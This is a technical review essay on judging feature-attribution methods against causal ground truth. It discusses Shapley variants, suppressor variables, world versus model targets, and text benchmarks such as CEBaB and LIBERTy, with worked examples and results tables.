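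Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model of bike rentals in Washington, DC. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Standard Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values split the weight between temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues find the causal values more natural in this case but accept that asymmetric values may suit events with a clear order in time.

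They also show that asymmetric values can change when the user adds a causal arrow with a strength of zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. If the user adds a zero-strength arrow from the first input to the second, the first input's credit falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both methods. They argue that causal Shapley values credit B for an effect that comes from A, since B would not be at 2 without A. They also object that asymmetric values always add A before B, so A never gets credit for an effect that appears only once B has been added. Their own method, DAG-SHAP, adds the arrows of the graph one at a time instead of the inputs. For our patient, it gives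 7 to A and 0 to B, and it differs from asymmetric values when inputs interact. Of the eight methods they compare, only DAG-SHAP has all four properties they ask for, though someone who wants direct effects would not ask for the same properties.

A credit of 0 therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored an input. DAG-SHAP and asymmetric values both give B a credit of 0, even though B has the larger coefficient in the model. *Null importance* (2026) notes more generally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends on the choice of v.

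Users of these methods don't have to draw a complete graph. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, needs only a partial causal order, in which several inputs can share a place. For causal Shapley values, users also specify whether confounding explains the links between inputs that share a place. In an example with census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, race and native country ahead of eight other inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts later inputs such as occupation and working hours. Frye and colleagues warn users to have a domain expert check the causal information before using it, because errors would cancel the benefit.

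### When the method and the answer key share a graph

If an evaluator uses the graph to decide that A 7, B 0 is correct, asymmetric Shapley values computed from the same graph will get full marks. Standard SHAP, which uses no graph, will give A 1, B 6 and fail, even though it describes the model's formula exactly. The test is circular because the choice of correct answer determines which method wins.

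Such a test can't detect a mistake in the graph either. If A and the noise in B both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, patients with a B of 2 have an average A of 0.8. If the expert had drawn the arrow from B to A by mistake, the asymmetric values would therefore become 6.8 for B and 0.2 for A. An answer key built from the same wrong graph would contain the same wrong values, so the method would still get a perfect score.

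A test with a shared graph can still show how well a method estimates effects from data and how much worse it does when the graph is wrong. Michiels and colleagues tested both. On invented SCMs with 100 to 1,000 inputs, their method ranked the root causes almost perfectly by their true effects, but they had given it each SCM's exact equations. When they gave it only the arrows and it learned the equations from data, the results barely changed.

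They then damaged the graph in a simulation of developing cells with about 2,400 genes. The correct answer was the set of genes that drive development. The method scored 98 with the correct graph, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. The table shows its scores after they altered the arrows among the driving genes.

| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
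|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| Arrows removed | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| Arrows reversed | 79 | 62 | 51 |

Extra arrows in an expert's graph would do little harm here, but arrows pointing the wrong way would do a lot. Michiels and colleagues also checked whether the method was just repeating the graph. Cells in the simulation go through six kinds of transition, each with its own regulating genes, but all the cells share one graph. The method ranked the right genes highly for all six transitions, while DeepSHAP did so for two. This is good evidence that the method used information about the individual cells.

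Another option is to withhold the experts' causal graph from the method being tested. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates its graph from the data, so an evaluator could test it against a graph that experts drew independently. A low score would be hard to interpret, however, because either graph could be wrong.

Circularity can also enter through the formula that divides the credit. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, propose a Causal Attribution Score, which despite its name is an explanation and not a mark for one. It explains how much each of several actions, such as giving a drug, contributes to their joint effect on an outcome in the world. The method estimates the average outcome for every combination of actions among people like the one in question. It then divides the joint effect with the Shapley formula and converts each action's contribution φ into a share:

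share of action j = |φ_j| / (sum of |φ| over all actions)

For example, suppose drug 1 alone lowers a patient's risk by 6 points, drug 2 alone does nothing, and both together lower it by 10. The Shapley formula gives drug 1 a contribution of 8 and drug 2 a contribution of 2, so their shares are 80% and 20%. Measuring each drug alone would give shares of 100% and 0%.

Georgiades and Varnava tested CAS on invented data with three actions whose effects interact and vary from person to person. They knew the equations behind the data, so they could calculate the true outcome for all eight combinations of actions. CAS estimated these outcomes from data on 2,200 simulated people. The table shows averages over eight runs.

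| Method | Average error in the shares | Found the action with the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.107 | 80.3% |
| Each action measured alone | 0.173 | 77.5% |
| Population-wide average effects | 0.213 | 76.2% |

CAS's advantage over measuring each action alone was larger when the interactions were stronger (0.091) and vanished when there were none (−0.003). Georgiades and Varnava present this pattern as the main evidence that CAS adds something, but they calculated the true shares with the same Shapley formula that CAS uses. That formula reduces to each action's effect alone only when there are no interactions, so measuring each action alone was bound to do worse against those shares when actions interacted.

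The test shows that CAS can recover Shapley shares from a moderate amount of data, with an average error of about 11 percentage points, but it doesn't independently justify using the Shapley formula to divide the effect. The three actions also have no arrows between them, so the test doesn't require choosing between giving A 1 and B 6 or giving A 7 and B 0.

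## Should an explanation match the world or the model?

A model can predict an outcome well without using its causes. Suppose a model scores the risk of organ failure from two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient's infection is severe, and a marker showing that the record comes from a referral hospital. The sickest patients go to that hospital, so the marker goes along with organ failure in the training data, although it harms nobody. The model learned the formula

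risk score = 0.9 × marker + 0.1 × severe infection

In the experts' causal graph, severe infection causes organ failure, but the marker does not. An evaluator scores each of two explanations by the share of credit it gives to true causes.

| Explanation | Credit to marker | Credit to severe infection | Score against the experts' graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

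The experts' graph is correct, but judging explanations against it still favors the false one. This could do real harm, because the model gives a risk score of only 0.1 to a patient with a severe infection at any other hospital, and 0.9 to a patient with a mild infection at the referral hospital. Buyers of the model would have learned about this problem from the faithful explanation, but would have found the false one reassuring.

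The example shows two possible targets for an explanation. The world ground truth is what causes the outcome in the world, whether or not the model uses it. The model ground truth is what drives the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the world. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make the same distinction and choose the model ground truth for their benchmark. By that standard, an explanation should report a spurious correlation if the model relies on one. Other researchers think this target is too narrow.

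### Can a causal model of the world explain an AI model?

Karimi's case for the true SCM as the missing ground truth rests on six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did it make this decision for this input?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

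According to the theorem, the true structural causal model (SCM) of the process that generated the data is sufficient to answer the questions about data, models and decisions. The theorem assumes that this SCM has no cycles or unmeasured confounders and that its noise variables are well defined. The proof uses the fact that an SCM determines the distribution of the data, the result of every intervention, and every counterfactual. Karimi matches these three to the questions about data, models and decisions, respectively.

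The hospital example shows a gap in this argument. An SCM of the data-generating process has equations for who gets a severe infection, who goes to the referral hospital and whose organs fail. None of these equations contains the model's weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Another developer could use the same data to train a model that relies only on severe infection. The SCM of the world would be the same for both models, but the correct answers to questions 3 and 4 would differ.

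Karimi's proof avoids this problem by including the AI model's inputs, hidden layers and outputs among the variables of the SCM. This works only because the model's formula becomes one of the SCM's equations. Someone has to get that equation by inspecting the model, since it can't be derived from medical knowledge. Elsewhere, Karimi distinguishes "the world's SCM", used to answer questions about bias in the environment, from "the model's SCM", used to answer questions about internal architecture. In effect there are two ground truths, and an expert causal graph describes only the world's.

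Answering some questions requires knowing both the model's formula and how the world works. Suppose a patient with a severe infection is at the referral hospital and has a risk score of 1.0, and we ask what the score would have been if the infection had been mild. The answer is 0.9 if the patient would still have gone to the referral hospital, and 0 if they would have stayed at their local hospital. We can't determine which from the formula alone, because it depends on how doctors refer patients.

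The other theorem, that no other SCM answers all six questions correctly, depends almost entirely on the assumption that any two SCMs disagree on at least one of the questions. Karimi calls such questions "separating" and defends the assumption by pointing out that if two SCMs fit the same data but differ in the direction of an arrow, they will disagree about some intervention.

That defence covers only differences in the arrows, while the theorem covers any difference in the equations or noise. Compare Y = X + U, where the noise U has a standard deviation of 1, with Y = X + 2U, where U has a standard deviation of 0.5. The equations and the noise differ, but both SCMs give the same answer to every question about X and Y, including counterfactual ones. The theorem holds only if the assumption rules out such pairs.

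The theorem also doesn't show which question an incorrect SCM will get wrong. A developer who can read the formula knows how much the marker adds to the score without knowing what causes organ failure. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies. The paper rejects the charge of tautology and compares the true SCM to the best possible classifier, which is also a theoretical limit. This is a reasonable defence of the SCM as an ideal, but it doesn't justify using experts' knowledge of a disease as ground truth for a model's internals.

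### Inputs that help without predicting anything

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that faithfulness is not enough. People use explanations to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to choose what to change in the world. These uses all require information about how the data came about. *Explainable AI needs formalization* therefore proposes a minimum standard, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives significant importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome.

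Many popular methods fail this standard because of inputs called suppressors. Let y be the outcome, +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let d be a disturbance that averages 0 and is unrelated to y. The model receives two inputs:

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

The best model subtracts one from the other:

f = x1 − x2 = (y + d) − d = y

This model is always right. On its own, x2 is useless because it has no relation to the outcome, and x1 is unreliable because the disturbance can hide the signal. If d is 3, x1 is 4 for an ill patient and 2 for a healthy one, but if d is −3, it is −2 for an ill patient and −4 for a healthy one. The model needs x2 in order to remove the disturbance from x1. (The toy data with which Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR worked in a similar way.)

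Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses the patient's age to judge whether the pressure is unusual. A faithful attribution would then give age some credit. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might take this for a mistake and lose trust in a good model.

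Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how common methods behave in a more general version of the case, where the disturbances in the two inputs are correlated but not necessarily identical. Most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues compiled a list of such methods from this and earlier work, which includes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that anyone who reads the weights 1 and −1 as importance will conclude that the two inputs contribute equally.

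Removal-based metrics don't detect this. If d has a variance of 4, replacing x2 with its average of 0 raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 4, and replacing x1 raises it to 5. An explanation that ranks x2 almost as high as x1 would therefore pass a removal test. A method called Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so it gives the suppressor no importance. But Pattern's scores would not show a developer that the model's predictions will be poor when x2 is missing.

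Whether the model uses x2 depends on what we change. If a clerk enters x2 one unit too high, the output falls by 1, but if the disturbance rises by one unit, x1 and x2 both rise and the output stays the same. In the medical example, a wrong age in the record changes the prediction, but ten more years of life would not, because the patient's normal blood pressure changes too. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases make it unclear what "using a feature" means. They also show that the model ground truth can itself depend on a causal graph, since we need one to work out how a change in the world would alter the model's inputs.

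The association standard is also different from an expert causal graph, as the inputs from the two examples show.

| Input | Causes the outcome | Associated with the outcome | Output changes if someone overwrites only this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe infection | Yes | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Hospital marker | No | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Age, used to adjust blood pressure | No | No | Yes |

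The hospital marker meets the association standard, so the standard would not expose the shortcut. Haufe and colleagues call the standard necessary but not sufficient. They also accept that no single explanation can serve everyone. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses. A doctor may want to know whether the model relies on something with no biological relevance, and a regulator may want to know whether race or sex unduly affects its decisions.

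The suppressor case proves that an explanation can disagree with experts even when the model, the explanation and the experts are all correct, but it does not show how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

### True to the model or true to the data

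Researchers had a similar argument about how Shapley values should fill in the unknown inputs. The observational version uses values that tend to accompany the known ones, while the interventional version ignores those links. The interventional version needs no causal graph because the intervention is on the model's input fields, whereas in the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, the intervention is on the world.

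*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that copies one of two related inputs. For example, suppose that the risk score equals the hospital marker, that half of the patients have the marker, and that the marker and severe infection are both present or both absent in 90% of patients. For a patient with both, the interventional version gives 0.5 to the marker and nothing to the infection. In the observational version, learning of the infection raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning of the marker raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders of learning these facts gives 0.3 to the marker and 0.2 to the infection, although the model ignores the infection.

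*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) objected to giving credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Supporters of the observational version replied that the interventional version tests the model on impossible records. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the right choice depends on the application, and gave an example for each side.

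For the interventional version, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They then changed each applicant's inputs to the average, one at a time, starting with the input with the largest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much setting the input to the average changes the model's score.

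For the observational version, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick only a few genes from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. However, interventional values did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours. For scientific discovery, it may be better to change the model than to make the explanation less faithful to the model.

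An explanation can also be true to the data without being true to the causes. The observational version shares credit among correlated inputs, whatever the reason for the correlation. It even credits the suppressor x2, because x2 improves the prediction once x1 is known. The two versions give the same result when all the inputs are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them in other cases as a controversy.

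### One answer key for many models

Many different models can make nearly the same predictions, and statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set. If almost every patient with a severe infection went to the referral hospital and hardly anyone else did, a model based on the marker and a model based on the infection would belong to the same set. A buyer would need explanations to tell the two models apart. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object that an answer key with one ideal explanation per patient rewards the same explanation for both models.

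They want metrics to follow three principles, which Rawal and colleagues first set out in 2025. "Local contextualization" means that the best explanation can change from one patient to another. "Model relativism" means that it can change when the model changes. "On-manifold evaluation" means that the score for a realistic record does not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones. Using an expert causal graph as a fixed answer key violates model relativism.

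The worked example supports a narrower objection, to coarse scoring. It uses linear models with two inputs and takes each model's own weights as the answer key, so the key changes with the model. Six common metrics give an explanation the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, because they compare only the order and signs of the numbers. A metric that compared their sizes would distinguish the two cases. The objection to using the same key for every model is stronger and doesn't depend on this example.

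AXE, their alternative, has no answer key. For each record, it works as follows:

1. Take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real records that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those records to predict its output for this one.

The score is the share of correct predictions. For one patient whom a neural network classified as diabetic, Rawal and colleagues calculated it using the top four inputs and five similar records. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

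In their test on ten models rigged to hide discrimination, explanations that named the protected attribute scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on AXE, while those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77. The decoys scored lower because they predicted the models' outputs much less well. A close proxy would be harder to detect. If the risk score copies the hospital marker, and severe infection agrees with the marker in 90% of patients, an explanation that names the infection would score about 0.9. The suppressor x2 would also appear uninformative on its own under AXE, although the model depends on it. AXE therefore measures which inputs are associated with a model's output, which makes it sensitive to differences between models but doesn't establish which inputs a model uses.

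### Grading the model and the explanation together

An explanation can also score low against experts' knowledge because of the model it explains. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, using chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. They trained a neural network to recognise 14 conditions and explained it with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influence the output. They then trained two copies of the network further, penalising Grad-CAM highlights outside the radiologists' outlines in one and inside them in the other.

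The table shows results for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central part of the chest). AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hit rate is the share of images in which the most strongly highlighted point lies inside the outline.

| Extra training | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
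|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The same explanation method had a hit rate of 0.93 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum with one network and 0.00 with another that was equally accurate. Baniecki and colleagues use this result to challenge an earlier study that blamed explanation methods for agreeing poorly with radiologists on the same kind of X-ray. The poor agreement may instead have arisen because the networks relied on the wrong parts of the images.

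But the experiment doesn't show that the altered networks used different parts of the image. The extra training acted directly on the explanation, so it may have changed what Grad-CAM highlights more than what the network computes. Baniecki and colleagues note that an explanation can change without any drop in the model's performance. The hit rate doesn't separate these possibilities, which supports their main claim that such benchmarks evaluate the model and the explanation method as a pair.

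The same happened with other pairs. For one combination of network and explanation method, the two kinds of extra training led to AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723, but the share of the most highlighted pixels that lay inside the outline differed by 24 percentage points on average.

Evaluators can compare explanation methods on a single fixed model, so that any difference in scores comes from the methods. But if that model relies on the hospital marker, the method that makes the model look best will still score highest.

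### When the targets agree, and what a mismatch can reveal

The two targets agree if the model has learned the equation that produces the outcome in the world and the evaluator asks about the same kind of effect in both. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose that all patients with a severe infection, and no others, go to the referral hospital and have organ failure. A model that uses only the marker would make perfect predictions, and a faithful explanation would correctly name the marker, even though the marker doesn't cause organ failure.

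*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that, in general, improving accuracy and faithfulness can't show that a model works in the same way as the world. Tests of accuracy compare predictions with outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model. Neither uses information about how the outcome comes about. A faithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to support with independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure they know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage people to skip this step and treat a fact about the model as a cause in the world.

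Benchmark makers can avoid the conflict by writing the causal structure of the data themselves and then calculating the right answers from the outputs of the model being explained, as Toker and colleagues do. When the data come from real patients, evaluators can still learn something from a mismatch with an expert causal graph if they check what caused it.

| Possible source of the mismatch | A check |
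|---|---|
| The explanation is unfaithful | Change the input and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Test the model at hospitals where the shortcut should not work |
| The input is a suppressor | See whether the input is unrelated to the outcome alone but improves predictions in combination |
| The experts' graph is wrong or incomplete | Look for evidence that does not come from the model, such as a trial |

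None of these checks is conclusive, and the check for faithfulness shares all the difficulties of removing inputs. But together they can turn a low score into a useful finding. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recounts a well-known case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate.

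An explanation that credited asthma with lowering the predicted risk was therefore faithful to the model, and the model's prediction matched the data. The doctors were also right about the disease, but a causal graph of the disease alone would have omitted treatment, through which asthma led to better survival. If a hospital had used the model to decide which patients to send home, it would have sent home patients with asthma, whose risk was low only because they had received intensive care.

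## What do benchmarks with a written-out causal model show?

Doctors could explain the asthma result because they knew how hospitals treated asthma patients. Benchmark designers can know this much about every variable if they write the structural causal model (SCM) themselves and generate the test data from it.

### From a causal graph to a measured effect

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a causal graph from published research and write an equation for each variable.
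2. Use the equations to draw a set of values for an imaginary person.
3. Have a language model write a text that expresses those values.
4. Change one concept, recompute every value downstream of it, and have the language model write the text again.
5. Run the explained model on both texts and record how its output changes.

An explanation method then has to estimate that change without seeing the second text.

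The concept effect for a single text, f(x′) − f(x), is called the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), and its average over the population is the causal concept effect (CaCE). Individual effects can cancel out in the average. For example, if removing a headache raises the predicted probability of migraine by 0.2 in half of the posts and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the CaCE is 0.

When a model gives probabilities for several classes, each effect is a list with one number per class. Suppose a model reads a patient's post and gives probabilities of 0.6 for migraine, 0.3 for sinusitis and 0.1 for influenza. After the patient's sensitivity to light is removed, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the ICaCE is (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The table also includes a second change and an explanation method's estimates of the effects of both changes.

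| Change | Measured effect | Explanation's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove light sensitivity | (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Add fever | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0, 0.3) |

Error distance measures how far the estimates are from the measured effects, so lower is better. It is the mean of three distances: the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two lists; the straight-line distance; and the difference between their lengths as vectors. For light sensitivity these are 0, 0.24 and 0.24, with a mean of 0.16. For fever the mean is 0.19.

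Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation puts the two effects in the right order. Subtracting the second measured effect from the first gives (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Doing the same with the estimates gives (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). Only the middle entries have the same sign, so the score is 1/3, where 1 is perfect and random signs would get about 1/2. The explanation has small errors but wrongly ranks fever as the more important concept. Conversely, halving every correct effect would produce errors but leave the order perfect.

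### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

This line of work started with *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which uses restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, producing 15,089 texts including the originals. Each edit changed what the review said about one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five. Five other workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the concept now had the intended value.

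Abraham and colleagues used the star ratings to compare the effect on human raters with the effect on a model. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the rating predicted by BERT, a small language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should report 1.42 for service, even though that figure overstates how much service matters to people.

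They then tested six explanation methods against a simple baseline called Approx. To estimate what would happen if the food were bad, Approx finds another review with bad food and otherwise the same concept values, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Most of the methods did worse than Approx, and only two matched it on any of the three distances. The comparison was uneven because Approx was given the change being evaluated and predicted labels for all four concepts, while several of the other methods were given neither.

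Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write the edited review instead. They told it to change one concept and hold any confounders fixed, then used the resulting change in the output of the model being explained as the explanation. They also trained a matching method that searches existing reviews for a good substitute. The table shows average errors on CEBaB across five explained models, using either one edited or matched review per change or the average over ten.

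| Method | Error, one text | Error, ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Their trained matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits performed clearly better than matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. When Gat and colleagues let their matching method also choose from the human-written edits, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. So a method can do well on CEBaB by coming close to what a crowdworker would have written.

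They also introduced order-faithfulness, a requirement on average effects, and proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet it. But the proof assumes that these counterfactuals give the same predictions, on average, as a real intervention would. Whether a language model's edits do so has to be tested, and CEBaB can't settle it because its reference texts are edits too.

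### Three invented worlds

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces the crowdworkers with SCMs. Its three datasets contain texts of about 310 to 350 words each.

| Dataset | Explained model predicts | Sources for the graph | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | No violence at work, verbal or physical violence | The Minnesota Nurses' Study of 2004, simplified | 1,317 |
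| Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Clinical papers on influenza and sinus headache, and the Cleveland Clinic's website | 932 |
| Personal statements for job applications | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | US labour statistics and critiques of automated hiring | 998 |

Each graph has at least eight variables, some of which affect others, whereas CEBaB's four concepts don't form such chains. In the medical graph, the disease causes seven symptoms, and two of these, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, also cause headache. The equation for headache is

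headache = 0.7 × migraine + 0.4 × sinusitis + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × congestion + noise

The two diseases count as 1 if present and 0 if not. Symptoms run from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), and the equation's result is rounded to a whole number in that range. For a patient with migraine, strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise value of −0.3, the equation gives 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1, a mild headache.

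LIBERTy follows Pearl's three steps to find out what would happen without the light sensitivity. The first step, abduction, recovers the patient's noise. This is easy here because the benchmark stores the noise when it creates the patient, although rounding means it could not be worked out exactly from the symptoms alone. The second step, action, sets light sensitivity to 0. The third, prediction, runs the equation again and gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which rounds to no headache. The new post therefore has to leave out both symptoms.

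The noise in the text must also stay fixed within a pair. If GPT-4o, which writes all the texts, chose its words at random, the two posts might tell different stories, and the explained model's output could change because of the story instead of the symptoms. Toker and colleagues therefore turned off random sampling. With no other source of variety, each combination of values would have produced one bland text, so they added two that stay the same within a pair. A persona supplies facts about the writer's job, hobbies and family, and a template supplies the structure of the text. For the medical posts, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 1,200 personas and derived templates from 1,310 posts on Reddit. GPT-4o receives the persona, the template and the concept values, but not the causal graph.

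Thirteen people checked samples of the results and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts. They rated the pairs of texts 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both if one thing had been different.

### The ranking reverses

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small ones, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), on 1,500 texts from each dataset. They used the other two, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, with instructions alone. The explanation methods could learn from a separate set of 500 texts without counterfactuals. The table gives averages for individual texts across the three datasets and all the models each method could explain.

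| Method | How it estimates an effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts, using a DeBERTa model trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds texts with similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
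| PT Match | Like FT Match, without the training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has Gemini edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | Erases the concept from the model's internal values | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptShap, ranks concepts only for a model as a whole. Its order-faithfulness on that task was between 0.33 and 0.45, worse than chance.

Generated counterfactuals, the best approach on CEBaB, did worse than every kind of matching on LIBERTy and ordered effects correctly about as often as random guessing. They did especially badly on the medical posts, scoring 0.36 overall and 0.10 when the explained model was Llama. These low scores probably reflect ties. If two edits both leave Llama's answer unchanged, their estimated effects are equal, which can't match the true order when the true effects differ.

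Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people and language models edit. Both change as little of the text as possible, so a language model scores well on CEBaB by imitating the human reference. On LIBERTy, the reference follows the equations. An editor asked to remove light sensitivity from our patient's post might well leave the headache in, but under the equations the headache goes too.

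This explanation fits the design, but it doesn't show that generated counterfactuals are generally a poor way to explain models. Gemini's instructions listed which concepts might change as a result but didn't include the equations or any other texts from the invented world. The matching methods had 500 texts that followed those equations. The result therefore matters for researchers who have data from the setting they are studying, but someone with only a prompt and a model has no texts to match against. Writing style may also have affected the result, because GPT-4o wrote both texts in every reference pair and all the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits.

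The choice of prompt accounts for little of the gap. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications and used the one that distinguishes confounders from mediators, which they describe as the best. In their table, another prompt had a slightly lower error, 0.54 against 0.57. Both errors are well above FT Match's 0.35 on the same dataset.

FT Match's winning score also needs some care because the method uses a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, and so is one of the five explained models, DeBERTa-v3. FT Match's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Without DeBERTa-v3, its average error rises to about 0.39, still below ConVecs at 0.46. For Llama, its order-faithfulness was only about 0.58. It is also unclear whether the method would win on other benchmarks, since on CEBaB, matching with a model trained to predict the star rating did no better than picking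 a random review.

The three concepts with the largest measured effects on GPT-4o's grading of job applicants were work experience, education and race. FT Match, the best method, listed education, work experience and age, so it missed race, the effect an auditor would most want to know about.

### Sensitivity to gender and race

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept, without any explanation method. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, averaged over the test pairs. If the predicted probabilities move from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the score is 2, the maximum. The last row gives the effect on the outcome itself, calculated from the SCM.

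| Model | Gender, violence | Race, violence | Gender, job applications | Race, job applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.192 | 0.350 | 0.432 | 0.715 |
| T5 | 0.743 | 0.421 | 0.398 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.314 | 0.691 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| True effect | 1.271 | 0.484 | 0.369 | 0.636 |

The last row is a fair target only for the three models trained on the invented data. Toker and colleagues note that Llama and GPT-4o react less to demographic concepts, and believe this is because of safety training by the models' developers.

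The full results support this only weakly. In the nurse interviews, Llama's scores for all seven concepts, including department and seniority, are between 0.208 and 0.227, so none of them affects its output much. An applicant's race affects GPT-4o's output more (0.417) than professional certificates (0.227) or volunteering (0.251) do.

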